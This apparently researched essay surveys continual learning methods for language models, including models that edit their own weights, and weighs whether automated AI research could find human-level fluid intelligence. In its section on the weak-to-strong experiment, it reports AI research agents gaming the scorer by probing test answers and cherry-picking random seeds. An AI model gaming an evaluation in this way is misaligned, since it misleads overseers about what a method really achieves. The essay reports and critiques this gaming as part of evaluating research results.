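Developers can already change a model's weights after release, but no published method has made a language model learn cumulatively over days. Existing methods store facts and correct particular faults fairly well. Forgetting, which researchers worried about for decades, has become less serious as models have grown. The harder problems are deciding what a model should learn from its own experience and checking that what it learned is true.

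### Remembering and understanding

A medical student learning to read chest X-rays might write down that a collapsed lung shows up as a thin line with none of the lung's fine markings beyond it. That day, she sees dozens of faint lines in an X-ray and can't tell which one matters. After several hundred X-rays, she sees the line at once. This lets her learn to tell it from a fold of skin, which makes a similar edge but has lung markings beyond it. If she wrote that down too, another student who read both notes would have all this information and still misread the X-ray.

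If Byrnes is right, a language model with saved notes is like the second student, because it reads the notes with the same weights as before. Notes are still enough for many purposes, such as recalling a customer's name or the command that starts a server, because these don't require a deeper understanding.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee understanding either, because a model can store a sentence in its weights and still be unable to use it. A better sign of understanding is how much easier the next lesson becomes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has already learned hundreds of concepts, so she learns the next one faster and may also understand the earlier ones better as a result. The essay calls this cumulative learning and describes it as the weakest part of current models' continual learning.

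There is still good reason to expect weight changes to help. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, has learned no modern molecular biology. Training it on modern textbooks would probably be a much easier way to get useful biology out of it than putting the same books in an enormous context window.

### Ways to put experience into the weights

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on recent experience. A developer collects records of the model's work, picks out the successful attempts and trains the model to make them more likely. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Since all its users share the model, this mostly teaches the model habits that help many programmers rather than the history of one company's code.

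Keeping a separate copy of a large model for every customer would be expensive, so researchers often use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of numbers that adjusts the model's fixed weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter can change the whole table by adding the product of a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table, which together hold only 65,536 numbers. It can make only the changes that can be written as such a product.

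Training a model directly on a document is a poor way to teach it the facts in that document. SEAL, a system from MIT, has the model write its own training data instead. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which might restate the facts, state their implications or choose training settings. The software then fine-tunes an adapter on this text and tests the updated model. The outer loop generates several self-edits, keeps the ones that improved the test result, and trains the model to write more like them.

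The main test used a 7-billion-weight model, which had to answer standard reading questions without seeing the passages again. It got about 33% right with no training, and training on the passages themselves barely helped. Training on its own notes raised the score to 47% after two rounds of the outer loop. The notes probably help because they state a fact in several ways. If a passage says that a certain bishop founded a town in 1240, training on that sentence makes the model more likely to produce the date after the town's name, but a question might begin with the bishop.

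This tests memory, using questions that people had written in advance. SEAL used scores on those questions to judge which notes were good, but a model in use has no such questions about what it has just read. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, also point out that SEAL discards the changed weights after each episode. When SEAL's developers applied a series of self-edits to one model, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

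Context distillation needs no exam. It uses the model twice, once as a teacher with a document in its context window and once as a student without it. Training adjusts the student's weights until it gives the same probabilities as the teacher. Suppose the document says that a meeting has moved, and the teacher gives Thursday a probability of 0.9 and Friday 0.1, while the student starts at 0.2 and 0.8. The student's penalty is

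−0.9 ln(0.2) − 0.1 ln(0.8) ≈ 1.47

It falls to about 0.33, its lowest possible value, when the student matches the teacher. After enough questions like this, the student behaves as if it had read the document.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* considers this an effective way to move skills from the context into the weights. But the student model can only learn what the teacher model worked out. Lepori and colleagues found that models often represent a new pattern well internally but then fail to use that representation, and distilling their answers would make the failure permanent. If the medical student's notes don't help a model read an X-ray when they are in its context window, distilling them into its weights won't help either.

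It also takes a separate training run for each document. Doc-to-LoRA, from Sakana AI, avoids this with a second network that reads a document and outputs an adapter for the main model in a single pass. Its developers trained the second network on many documents to produce adapters that make the main model answer as if the document were in its context. The main model can then absorb a new document in seconds. In one test, the developers hid a fact in a text more than four times as long as the main model's context window, and the adapted model recalled it almost perfectly.

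Doc-to-LoRA is a kind of meta-learning, since it learns to turn documents into weight changes. But it is still trained to match what the main model would have got from reading the document. Finding a hidden fact in a document also doesn't require understanding the rest of the text.

### Is forgetting still the main obstacle?

Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, because the same weights serve both. For example, a network with two weights might output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Training on task A teaches it to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and it does so by setting both weights to 1. In task B, it must output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Gradient descent on task B alone raises *w*₁ to 3 but leaves *w*₂ at 1, because the second input is 0. The network now outputs 4 on task A. Alternating between the two tasks during training would lead it to weights of 3 and −1, which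 satisfy both.

Researchers call this catastrophic interference. In one theory of human memory, the brain avoids it with something like alternating practice. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, then the rest of the cortex learns it slowly, mixed in with other experiences. AI researchers copied the idea by replaying old examples during new training. As the number of tasks grew, storing all those examples began to look impractical, and researchers developed many other methods, such as limiting changes to the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.

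According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, much continual learning research focused on the wrong problems. Researchers usually trained small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, on long series of tasks. In larger networks, learning a new task disrupts old ones much less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and pretraining reduces the disruption further. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the network often keeps most of the relevant knowledge in its earlier layers, and retraining the last layer can restore the skill. According to the essay, standard techniques also reduce loss of plasticity, in which old learning makes new learning harder, and this problem may partly be an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly between tasks.

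The essay's best argument is that companies already train language models in a series of different stages, from web text to conversations to reinforcement learning, and the models wouldn't work if each stage erased what they had learned in the one before. This is convincing for stages that a developer has designed and tested. A model that updated itself every hour for a year on whatever its users asked would be a much harder case, and SEAL's gradual losses suggest that forgetting is still a problem. People forget things too, and a surgeon who stops operating loses some of her skill. A continual learner could forget a lot and still be useful, as long as it kept its general abilities and could relearn the rest quickly.

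### What should a model learn from?

Suppose a model spends an afternoon trying to fix a program that keeps crashing. It tries six changes, and after the sixth, which makes the program wait longer for a server, the crashes stop. The model could conclude that this server is slow, that waiting longer fixes crashes in general, or that it should have read the error log first. The change may also have done nothing, because someone restarted the server. Fine-tuning on a record of the afternoon makes the model more likely to repeat everything in it, including the five changes that failed. If an automated check rewards the attempt because the crashes stopped, the model may just learn to make programs wait longer.

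An experienced programmer would try to work out which lesson is likely to hold next time, perhaps by undoing the change to see whether the crashes return. This takes some understanding of the problem, so a model needs some fluid intelligence to learn well from its own experience. Users' reactions are an unreliable substitute. A user may thank the model for an answer she later finds was wrong, and training on her thanks would pass the mistake on to other people.

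Commercial confidentiality also limits learning during use, because many businesses won't let a developer train on their internal documents. A separate adapter for each customer would keep that information apart, but then the model's experience at one company wouldn't help it at the next. A person who changes jobs can keep the general lessons she learned and leave the confidential details behind. Software that filtered a model's experience in the same way would have to distinguish general lessons from confidential details.

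### Can a model set its own exercises?

A person stuck on a piano passage makes exercises out of it and practises them until she can play it. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post suggested that software might set similar exercises for a model. Suppose a model has to use a company's private code library and keeps misusing one function. It could write 200 short programs that call the function, predict what each will print, run them all, and train on the results. Running the programs shows whether each prediction was right, so the model can learn something that wasn't in its training data.

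Zhang and Li cite two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which models propose tasks and train by solving them. Absolute Zero poses its problems as short programs and gets the right answers by running them. R-Zero has no such check for its questions, so it treats the most common answer from several attempts as correct.

Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, so it works only if the model is already more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model makes five independent attempts. If it's right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If it's right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, and training on the result will make the model worse. A model that makes exercises about its own gaps will be working mostly on questions it tends to get wrong.

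Real experiments are a better check but can be slow. A model that doesn't understand why a firm's customers are leaving could invent a thousand imaginary customers, but they would only behave as it already expects. It would have to ask real customers, or try a change and wait a few months. Self-made practice therefore looks most promising for programming and mathematics, where models are already strongest.

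### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, several groups reported that language models can improve a network by choosing new values for its weights, without any training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, an 800-million-weight model. Astra could read Qwen's weights, see its answers to practice problems and write programs to change individual weights. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated this across seven kinds of test and added a 9-billion-weight model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-weight model edit itself with the same sort of access. Zhang and Li did this with a newer model of the same size, and had the edited model write the next edit.

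These are the best results on mathematics problems that the editor hadn't seen:

| Study | Editor | Edited model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-9B | 97.7% | 97.4% (edit rejected) |
| Fan and colleagues | the model itself | Qwen3.5-27B | 57.2% | 63.8% |
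| Zhang and Li | the model itself | Qwen3.8-27B | 76.3% | 77.8% |

The large gains came from repairing a fault in the smallest model, which tended to repeat itself endlessly. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed about 131,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens then fell from 93% to 33.1%, according to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). When Takehi and colleagues tried the method on a model that rarely repeated itself, they found no significant improvement, because its mistakes in algebra and arithmetic didn't come from a single fault.

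Hu and colleagues' results fit this. The 9-billion-weight model had almost no room to improve on mathematics. It scored only 34.6% on medical questions, but Astra's best edit lowered that score by about a point. Astra's edits raised its scores by 3.0 points on science problems and 1.9 on following instructions. In six of 16 runs, Astra kept the original weights. The method was also unreliable where it worked. Three separate attempts to improve the small model's mathematics gained 29, 27 and 5 points.

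The 27-billion-weight model's own edit seems to have worked in a similar way. In an early session, it wrote that 80.5% of its answers were cut off at the 4,096-token limit, but that 96% of the finished ones were right. At those rates, about 19% of all its answers would be right. If an edit let it finish 30%, about 29% would be right, even if the model had learned no mathematics. Its most successful edit, in a later session, added 0.5 to one number in each layer of a certain type, and fewer of its answers were then cut off.

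Fan and colleagues say that the model kept improving over eight sessions. It submitted an edit in three of them, each better than the last. But the edits didn't accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and each accepted edit replaced the previous one.

In a second task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of weights in a copy of the model with noise, leaving it unable to solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty part and capped the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Smaller models given the same tools either made no edit or broke themselves. However, the repair only restored abilities the model had before the damage.

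Zhang and Li's edits did accumulate. In each round, the current model wrote eight candidate edits, and the software merged the best one into the model's weights if it improved the score on 500 hidden problems. The edited model then wrote the next eight. Over five rounds, the gains on those problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Choosing the best of eight candidates will pick up some lucky ones, so the score on 500 separate test problems is a better guide. On the test problems, the model gained 1.45 points, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error. They had also suggested a typical edit in their instructions, weakening whatever distinguishes the network's activity on wrong answers from its activity on right ones.

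It's unclear how well the editors understand what they are changing. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a good human researcher could have done everything in the original post. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks Astra could do it only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests how well a different model can tell from a network's weights what the network was trained to do, and concludes that the model did some local arithmetic and relied on prior knowledge, but didn't trace how information flows through the network. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, says that some of the original post's eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers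 to toy problems.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *WeightCode*, that a language model can write programs that install new abilities in a network. They also report adding a second ability to an edited network without losing the first. But people supply the rules or examples that define each ability, and keeping two abilities is easier than cumulative learning, where the first has to help with the second.

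### Can a closed system teach itself new concepts?

Byrnes claims that a closed system of language models, which gets no new training data from people, can't put useful new concepts into its own weights. This follows from his view of notes. If a model can't understand eigenvectors from its own explanation of them, training on the explanation will teach it only to repeat the explanation. SEAL and context distillation seem open to the same objection, because they start from what the model could already work out in its context window.

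AlphaZero is an obvious counterexample to a broader version of the claim, because it learned Go without human games and put a great deal of new understanding into its weights. But it wasn't a language model, and it could use the rules of Go to determine who had won every game. A language model working on formal mathematics has a similar signal, because software can check each step of a proof. The software can't check whether a new definition is worth having, though, and a new field of mathematics depends on good definitions. A developer might reward a definition for shortening the proofs of many later theorems, but that reward would arrive only after the model had done a lot of work with the definition.

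A more direct reply is that a closed system could advance in small steps. Under Byrnes's argument about depth, a model can still follow a short chain of new ideas within its context window, say ten. If distillation then built those ten into the weights so thoroughly that the model could use them without effort, the next session could begin at the eleventh. After a hundred sessions the chain would be a thousand ideas long, though the model would never have had to follow more than ten at a time. For this to work, distillation would have to turn each idea into something the network can think with, as practice did for the medical student, but the published tests mostly measure whether a model can recall facts.

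Other people doubt that the dispute matters much in practice. They expect good notes to provide most of the benefits of continual learning, and think developers could train models to write them. A model would do one task, write notes, then start a related task with only those notes, and its reward would depend on how well it did on both. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also says that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A model might learn a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician and still discover something in it. But a model that succeeded in either of these ways would still lack human-level long-run adaptation.

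The essay leaves open whether combining existing methods would be enough. A model could write notes, look them up when needed and distil the important ones into its weights, and the main barriers might be cost and engineering. Alternatively, learning in the context window and learning in the weights may need to merge. Changes to the connections in a brain last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime, while a language model learns one way within a session and in a completely separate way between training runs.

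The reply about small steps would be much stronger if a model had learned one idea, stored it in its weights, and then learned another that it couldn't have learned without the first. Nobody has shown this with any of these methods, over any period. Zhang and Li's five rounds come closest, because earlier edits had changed the model that wrote each new one. The model could also look up the programs and scores of earlier attempts when it wrote a new edit. But every round used the same kind of mathematics problem, and Zhang and Li didn't test whether any later edit depended on a discovery from an earlier round.

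## Could automated research find the missing method?

Automated AI research could find a route to human-level fluid intelligence, but only if more research of today's kind would uncover one and AI systems can do that research without already having such intelligence themselves. There is some evidence for both conditions, but much less for long-run adaptation than for short-run adaptation. Long-run adaptation is also harder to research, because a proper test of each new method could take days.

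### The argument and its dates

Greenblatt expects automated research to succeed if nothing else does. His argument has three steps:

1. Developers will be able to train models to do the AI research that people do today, even if those models still rely mostly on crystallized intelligence.
2. A company can run a great many copies of such a model, so it will do far more research than its human staff could.
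3. That research will find a way to human-level fluid intelligence.

When Benson-Tilsen asked how much each consideration mattered to him, Greenblatt gave rough weights. He gave half the weight to extrapolating current progress towards automated research, including the speed-up from partly automating it, a quarter to what the automated researchers would then find, and a quarter to extrapolating the improvement in fluid intelligence itself, which he expects to continue in the meantime. These weights measure importance, not probability, and he warned that they might change if he thought about them more.

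In his original post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate AI research within 5.5 years and a 25% chance within 2.5. He expected AI to exceed people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after full automation. In the comments, his median estimate was about six years for full automation and about nine for fluid intelligence at the level of top human experts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, and called his guesses unstable.

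The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" also moved closer, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Automating coding is easier than automating research, which also involves choosing what to investigate.

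Benson-Tilsen gives AGI about a 5% chance within ten years. Some of these estimates may depend a lot on whom the forecaster has been listening to. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen's dialogue partner says his estimate has mostly depended on whom he talked to last. After talking to Benson-Tilsen, he expects superintelligence to take decades.

### Is the argument circular?

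Benson-Tilsen accepts that automated researchers that were better than the best people at everything could probably find a method. He doesn't see how they would get that good while still relying mostly on crystallized intelligence. If inventing the method takes fluid intelligence, automated researchers could invent it only if they already had fluid intelligence, in which case somebody must have found the method before them.

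In the dialogue, he says that children largely work out for themselves how to think about chairs, rather than mainly copying the concept from other people, and then learn that the word "chair" goes with the idea. He thinks language models lack this way of getting ideas. A researcher looking for an undiscovered way of learning has nobody to copy the idea from.

Greenblatt denies that the argument is circular. He thinks a large amount of research roughly like today's would probably produce human-level fluid intelligence, and that AI systems could do that research without very high fluid intelligence. He does expect that by then, on the relevant tasks, they will adapt over a few months as well as somewhat weaker human scientists and engineers do.

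Automated research can find the missing method only if both of these claims are true. If today's kind of research would find it but takes first-rate fluid intelligence, the models can't do that research. If the models can do the research but it wouldn't find the method, running a million copies of them only produces more research of the wrong kind.

Evolution produced fluid intelligence without having any, so the strict version of the circularity objection, that only a system with fluid intelligence could find the missing method, is wrong. But evolution needed an enormous number of lives, and an AI company can't afford a search that large. The practical question is how much insight a company could replace with a large number of experiments.

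Greenblatt's reply also assumes that models can adapt over a few months. That is long-run adaptation, even if they can do it only in AI research, and no published training method has produced it so far. Existing methods would therefore have to give models a moderate, narrow form of the ability, perhaps through practice on research tasks, before the models could look for a more general form.

The two claims are also in tension, because the more routine today's research is, the easier it is to automate, but the less likely it seems to contain the missing insight. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the work models will soon automate probably isn't the work that leads to AGI. A commenter who briefs policymakers on AI replied that writing software and inventing algorithms seem to require many of the same mental operations, so progress in one should mean progress in the other.

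Benson-Tilsen thinks this reasoning works for people but not for models. A person learns to write excellent software by using general intelligence, so the software is good evidence of that intelligence. A model may have gained much of its skill by copying the results of people's intelligence. His objection is weaker where models improve through trial and error, which the commenter thinks is now the source of most of their problem-solving ability.

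### How much of today's research is routine?

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt finds that models are strongest at software tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas. A model can write a set of tests and keep fixing its program until it passes them, so most of its mistakes do little harm. He estimated that, by March 2026, public models could complete about half of such tasks that take a person between a month and several years.

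Not much AI research is like this. The exceptions include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification and building many internal tools. Most other research at AI companies needs expensive experiments, or judgement about which idea to try, how to set it up and what the results mean. Greenblatt calls this judgement "taste" and thinks models' taste is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. In his trials, models weren't very good at finding promising ideas or choosing between them.

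At the current rate, he thinks AI is at least several years from matching the best human researchers at using expensive experiments well. But he also thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up considerably if people gave them ideas. This supports his claim that models can do much of today's research with limited fluid intelligence, but it leaves open whether such research would find the missing method.

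### Did obvious ideas get AI this far?

The commenter who briefs policymakers argued that automated research would probably find the missing method, because AI research mostly consists of listing 20 obvious ideas and trying them. He compared this to a blind search, which researchers jokingly call "grad-student descent". He isn't an AI researcher, but says he had thought of several major advances before companies got them to work. These included training bigger models on more data, having models practise on automatically generated mathematics and programming problems, and giving them software that lets them act. If ideas this simple were enough, models could soon list and try them without human researchers.

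He conceded that he couldn't have invented the attention operation without much more expertise. But another commenter pointed out that attention existed before *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and that trying a network without the other usual components wasn't a very strange idea. So even the transformer may have depended as much on good execution as on insight.

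Benson-Tilsen again replies that obvious ideas worked because the training text already contained the abilities. If so, simple methods shouldn't produce much ability to learn from data that people didn't write.

They have produced some in models trained only on genomes or random programs, which is hard to explain as extraction alone. But those models showed only short-run adaptation, so Benson-Tilsen's explanation is too strong for that kind but could still be right about long-run adaptation.

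People can also easily overestimate obvious ideas in hindsight, because they remember the ones that worked. Brain-like learning rules and methods for continual learning were fairly obvious too, and they haven't produced long-run adaptation. An automated research programme would presumably start with ideas like these. It might have more success, since most earlier attempts used small networks, and some ideas may work only in large ones.

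### When would more attempts help?

A sceptic in a related discussion pointed out that a laptop could generate and run a random Python program every five minutes. It would eventually produce AGI, but that doesn't help us predict when. More attempts help only if each one has a reasonable chance of success.

Suppose human researchers can test 1,000 ideas a year and automated researchers can test 100,000. If each idea independently has a probability *p* of being the missing method, the chance of finding it within *N* attempts is

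1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Chance that one idea works | 1,000 ideas | 100,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Automation makes the biggest difference if the share of ideas that work is somewhere between one in 500 and one in a billion. At the high end, people will probably find a working idea soon anyway, and at the low end even automation hardly helps. Nobody knows whether the real figure lies in between. Better taste in choosing ideas would raise the chance that each attempt works, so a company with poor taste needs many more attempts to do as well.

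Even the optimists are unsure how much is missing. The commenter gave a 40% chance that fairly ordinary research on current systems would soon lead to strong fluid intelligence, and another 30% that it would also take one or two big insights. He said he couldn't really tell whether the missing piece is a key idea or only engineering.

### What happens to the work AI can't do?

Automating most research doesn't speed up the whole by the same amount. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work that goes into a year-long project, and people still have to do the other 20%. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes

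0.2 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.28 years

so research runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 0.2 years, so it could never run more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Benson-Tilsen expects a speed-up of about 1.5 or 2 times, because he thinks people will still have to do the most important work.

By the same calculation, a fourfold productivity gain is possible only if AI speeds up at least 75% of the work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists a post by Greenblatt called *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. He evidently considers a gain that large very significant, and his wording suggests he doubts it happened. Even if employees did become four times more productive, research might not speed up as much, since they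 may have to wait for experiments to finish.

The fivefold limit already assumes that automation would free researchers to work on whatever AI couldn't do. In a laboratory where 20 people choose and interpret experiments and 80 carry them out, AI might take over the work of the 80. If those 80 people were as good as the 20 at choosing and interpreting experiments, the laboratory would have five times as many people doing that work. If they were only half as good, the gain would be threefold. Benson-Tilsen similarly objects that people don't move easily into the hardest work.

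The commenter expects larger gains. Researchers who see the results of many more experiments may develop better intuition, which would speed up the human part too. If AI automates most work across the economy, talented people from other fields could join these researchers, with a huge financial incentive to find what the models still lack. Ten times as many capable people would raise the limit from five to 50 if their work added up perfectly, but many would probably pursue the same ideas.

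Benson-Tilsen hadn't considered a scenario in which a hundred thousand people with technical doctorates all work on AGI. He said that this would substantially shorten his forecast if it were likely, but his first reaction was sceptical. He thinks models are less useful, and people's work less routine, than the commenter supposes. He also expects, or at least hopes for, strong political pressure to stop such an effort.

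He points out that the Industrial Revolution, computers and the internet also freed up people's time and probably brought AGI closer, but on no particular schedule. The commenter replied that many discoveries still separated those inventions from AGI, whereas now there may be only one or two left. They disagree about how much work remains. At 3.6 times today's pace, 30 years of research would take a little over eight years, but 200 years of research would still take about 56.

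The limit disappears if AI can also do the last 20%, which is what Greenblatt means by full automation. But this would require judgement that models currently lack, and possibly the ability to adapt over months, which he expects them to have by then.

### Why is long-run adaptation hard to research?

To test whether a method produces long-run adaptation, researchers have to give the model something unfamiliar and enough time to build on what it learns. If each test took five days and every new idea depended on the last result, researchers could go through 73 rounds of ideas in a year. With a five-minute test, they could go through about 105,000. Testing many methods at once would let them try more ideas in each round without increasing the number of rounds.

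They would also have to repeat each test. Suppose a new method raises the share of projects a model completes from 50% to 70%. If the model made only 20 attempts with the method and 20 without it, luck could easily produce a difference that big, so the researchers might want 100 of each. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 21.6 million tokens in five days, so 200 attempts of that length would take about 4.3 billion. Microsoft AI used about 7,000 times as many tokens to pretrain its reasoning model, so a large company could run many such tests. Testing a method would take much more compute if it required pretraining a new model each time.

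A model may also work faster than a person. If it works ten times as fast, it can do a month's work in about three days, so a five-day test could involve a lot of learning. But speed doesn't help when the model has to wait for a chemical reaction or for customers to respond to a change.

Good test projects would be hard to find as well. They have to be unfamiliar and require learning that a page of notes couldn't pass on. If researchers repeatedly chose methods by their results on the same ten projects, they would end up with methods that suited those projects, much as practice on similar puzzles can inflate ARC-AGI scores.

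Long-run adaptation is therefore among the research problems that suit current models least. Greenblatt attributes their success at easily checked tasks to companies' ability to train them on such tasks and the models' ability to keep checking and correcting their own work. Slow, expensive tests weaken both advantages. They also make it more important to choose the right idea before testing it, and models are bad at judging which ideas are promising.

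### Could short tests stand in for long ones?

Researchers could use a short test to reject most methods and run the long test only on those that pass. Suppose they have 1,000 candidates, of which one works. A short test that passes 90% of good methods and 5% of bad ones would probably let the good one through, along with about 50 bad ones. They could then run the long test on all the methods that passed at the same time. So the short test doesn't need to be very accurate, provided it rarely rejects a method that works.

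One possible test would use an invented subject with 20 ideas, each depending on the one before. Researchers could teach the ideas to a model in order and count how many examples it needed for each. As with longer tasks, they would then compare the model with a fresh copy that had only a page of notes on the earlier ideas. The test might take an hour. But an invented subject has a fixed structure, unlike real research, where the question often changes.

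Wu and colleagues' model kept improving for much longer than the stretches it was trained on, but the problems it worked on never changed.

Small or short tests can also be misleading. Tests on small networks made forgetting look like a bigger obstacle to continual learning than it is in large ones. Researchers could also reject the right method if they tested it too briefly. They would probably abandon Gwern's proposed network, for example, if they checked it before it began to generalise.

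To validate a short test, researchers would need to compare its results with those of long tests, including some taken by learners known to succeed. Currently, the only such learners are people and perhaps some animals. The evidence for the investment theory is mixed, so the link between short tests and later learning is uncertain even in people, and it could be weaker still in AI systems.

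## What has automated AI research found so far?

Automated research has found better methods for many problems where a program can score each attempt, including a better way for game-playing agents to learn. It has done much worse when the AI also had to decide what was worth investigating. No published result has made a language model better at adapting over the long run.

### Raising a given score

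Anthropic's experiment in training a model with the help of a weaker one was the most narrowly specified. In the main task, a weak model guesses which of two chat replies people prefer, and some of its guesses are wrong. The goal is for a strong model to learn from these guesses and perform nearly as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

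The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that reached 75% would score 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. One of their simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and scored 0.68.

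The comparison favours the agents, because they worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work for 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways the team had not predicted. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score went up. Some agents also trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.

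So it matters whether the methods worked on other tasks and models. The best one also worked for judging mathematics and computer code, while the second one that Wen and colleagues tried worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also took a method that had earlier scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production software. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

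The agents also did much better when people gave each one a different general direction to start from than when all nine chose for themselves, because the undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches. Wen and colleagues suggest that automated research may need diversity more than taste. That seems plausible when tests are quick. A training run took less than two hours, so 800 hours was enough for at least 400 runs. If each run took five days, nine agents would need more than seven months to do 400.

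Other systems have also needed many attempts. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a system work on three problems for up to a month, starting from the best human methods they had selected. It came up with about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and found 21 that led to advances. It increased a language model's writing speed from 190 to 194 tokens a second. It also improved accuracy at identifying which of several cooperating AI agents had caused a failure, from 17% to 47% on one set of cases. Three human experts checked the output and filtered out false claims.

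About one tested idea in 50 worked, which shows that a system can make progress with mostly bad ideas if it can score them reliably. We can't infer from this rate how rare the missing method for fluid intelligence is, because human researchers would probably have found it already if it were that common.

### Designing part of an AI system

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) let an AI system redesign a model's architecture, training data or reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the system looked up relevant papers and its own earlier results, wrote a new design, tested it and recorded what it had learned.

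The architecture task was to improve linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, so the work only doubles. The system had to beat DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by humans. It tested its ideas on tiny models first, then tested the promising ones on larger models.

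After 1,773 rounds, 105 designs had beaten DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at a larger size, and the best averaged 52.01% over 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet. They point out that this 0.97-point gain is nearly three times the gain from Mamba2, a recent human design. But the system had used ten of the benchmarks in its search. The best design gained 1.52 points on those ten and 0.25 on the other six.

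Most of the good designs were also close to known ideas. The system started with about 150 notes from 100 human-written papers. The researchers classified about seven of the 105 successful designs (6.6%) as novel. The rest came from the papers or from the system's earlier trials. This fits Greenblatt's view that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and it suggests that AI can do some of that research.

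The same system also wrote rules for cleaning training data. A 3-billion-weight model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1% over 18 benchmarks, up from 40.2% on the original text. The largest gains were on knowledge-heavy tests. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell slightly, from 26.8% to 26.2%. The cleaned data therefore seems to have added mainly crystallized intelligence.

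For reinforcement learning, the system tried to improve on the GRPO algorithm. Ten of its algorithms outperformed GRPO on a small model, and three of these gave clear gains in every area tested on a larger one. The best raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 20% to 31.7%, a gain of three or four of the 30 problems.

One of the new algorithms shows how modest the changes can be. It compares each attempt's reward with that of every other attempt, shrinks each difference with the tanh function, and takes the average. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, with rewards of 1 and 0. A successful attempt beats six of the seven others, and tanh(1) is about 0.76, so it gets

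(6/7) × 0.76 ≈ +0.65

and a failed attempt gets −(2/7) × 0.76 ≈ −0.22. Simply subtracting the average reward gives +0.75 and −0.25, which are in the same proportion. For pass-or-fail rewards, then, this step amounts to the older method multiplied by 0.87. The algorithm also changes the limits on each update and randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens, so any improvement for pass-or-fail tasks probably came from those changes or from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It still rewards separate attempts at short problems, and nothing in it would teach a model to build on what it learned last week.

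### Can a search find a better way to learn?

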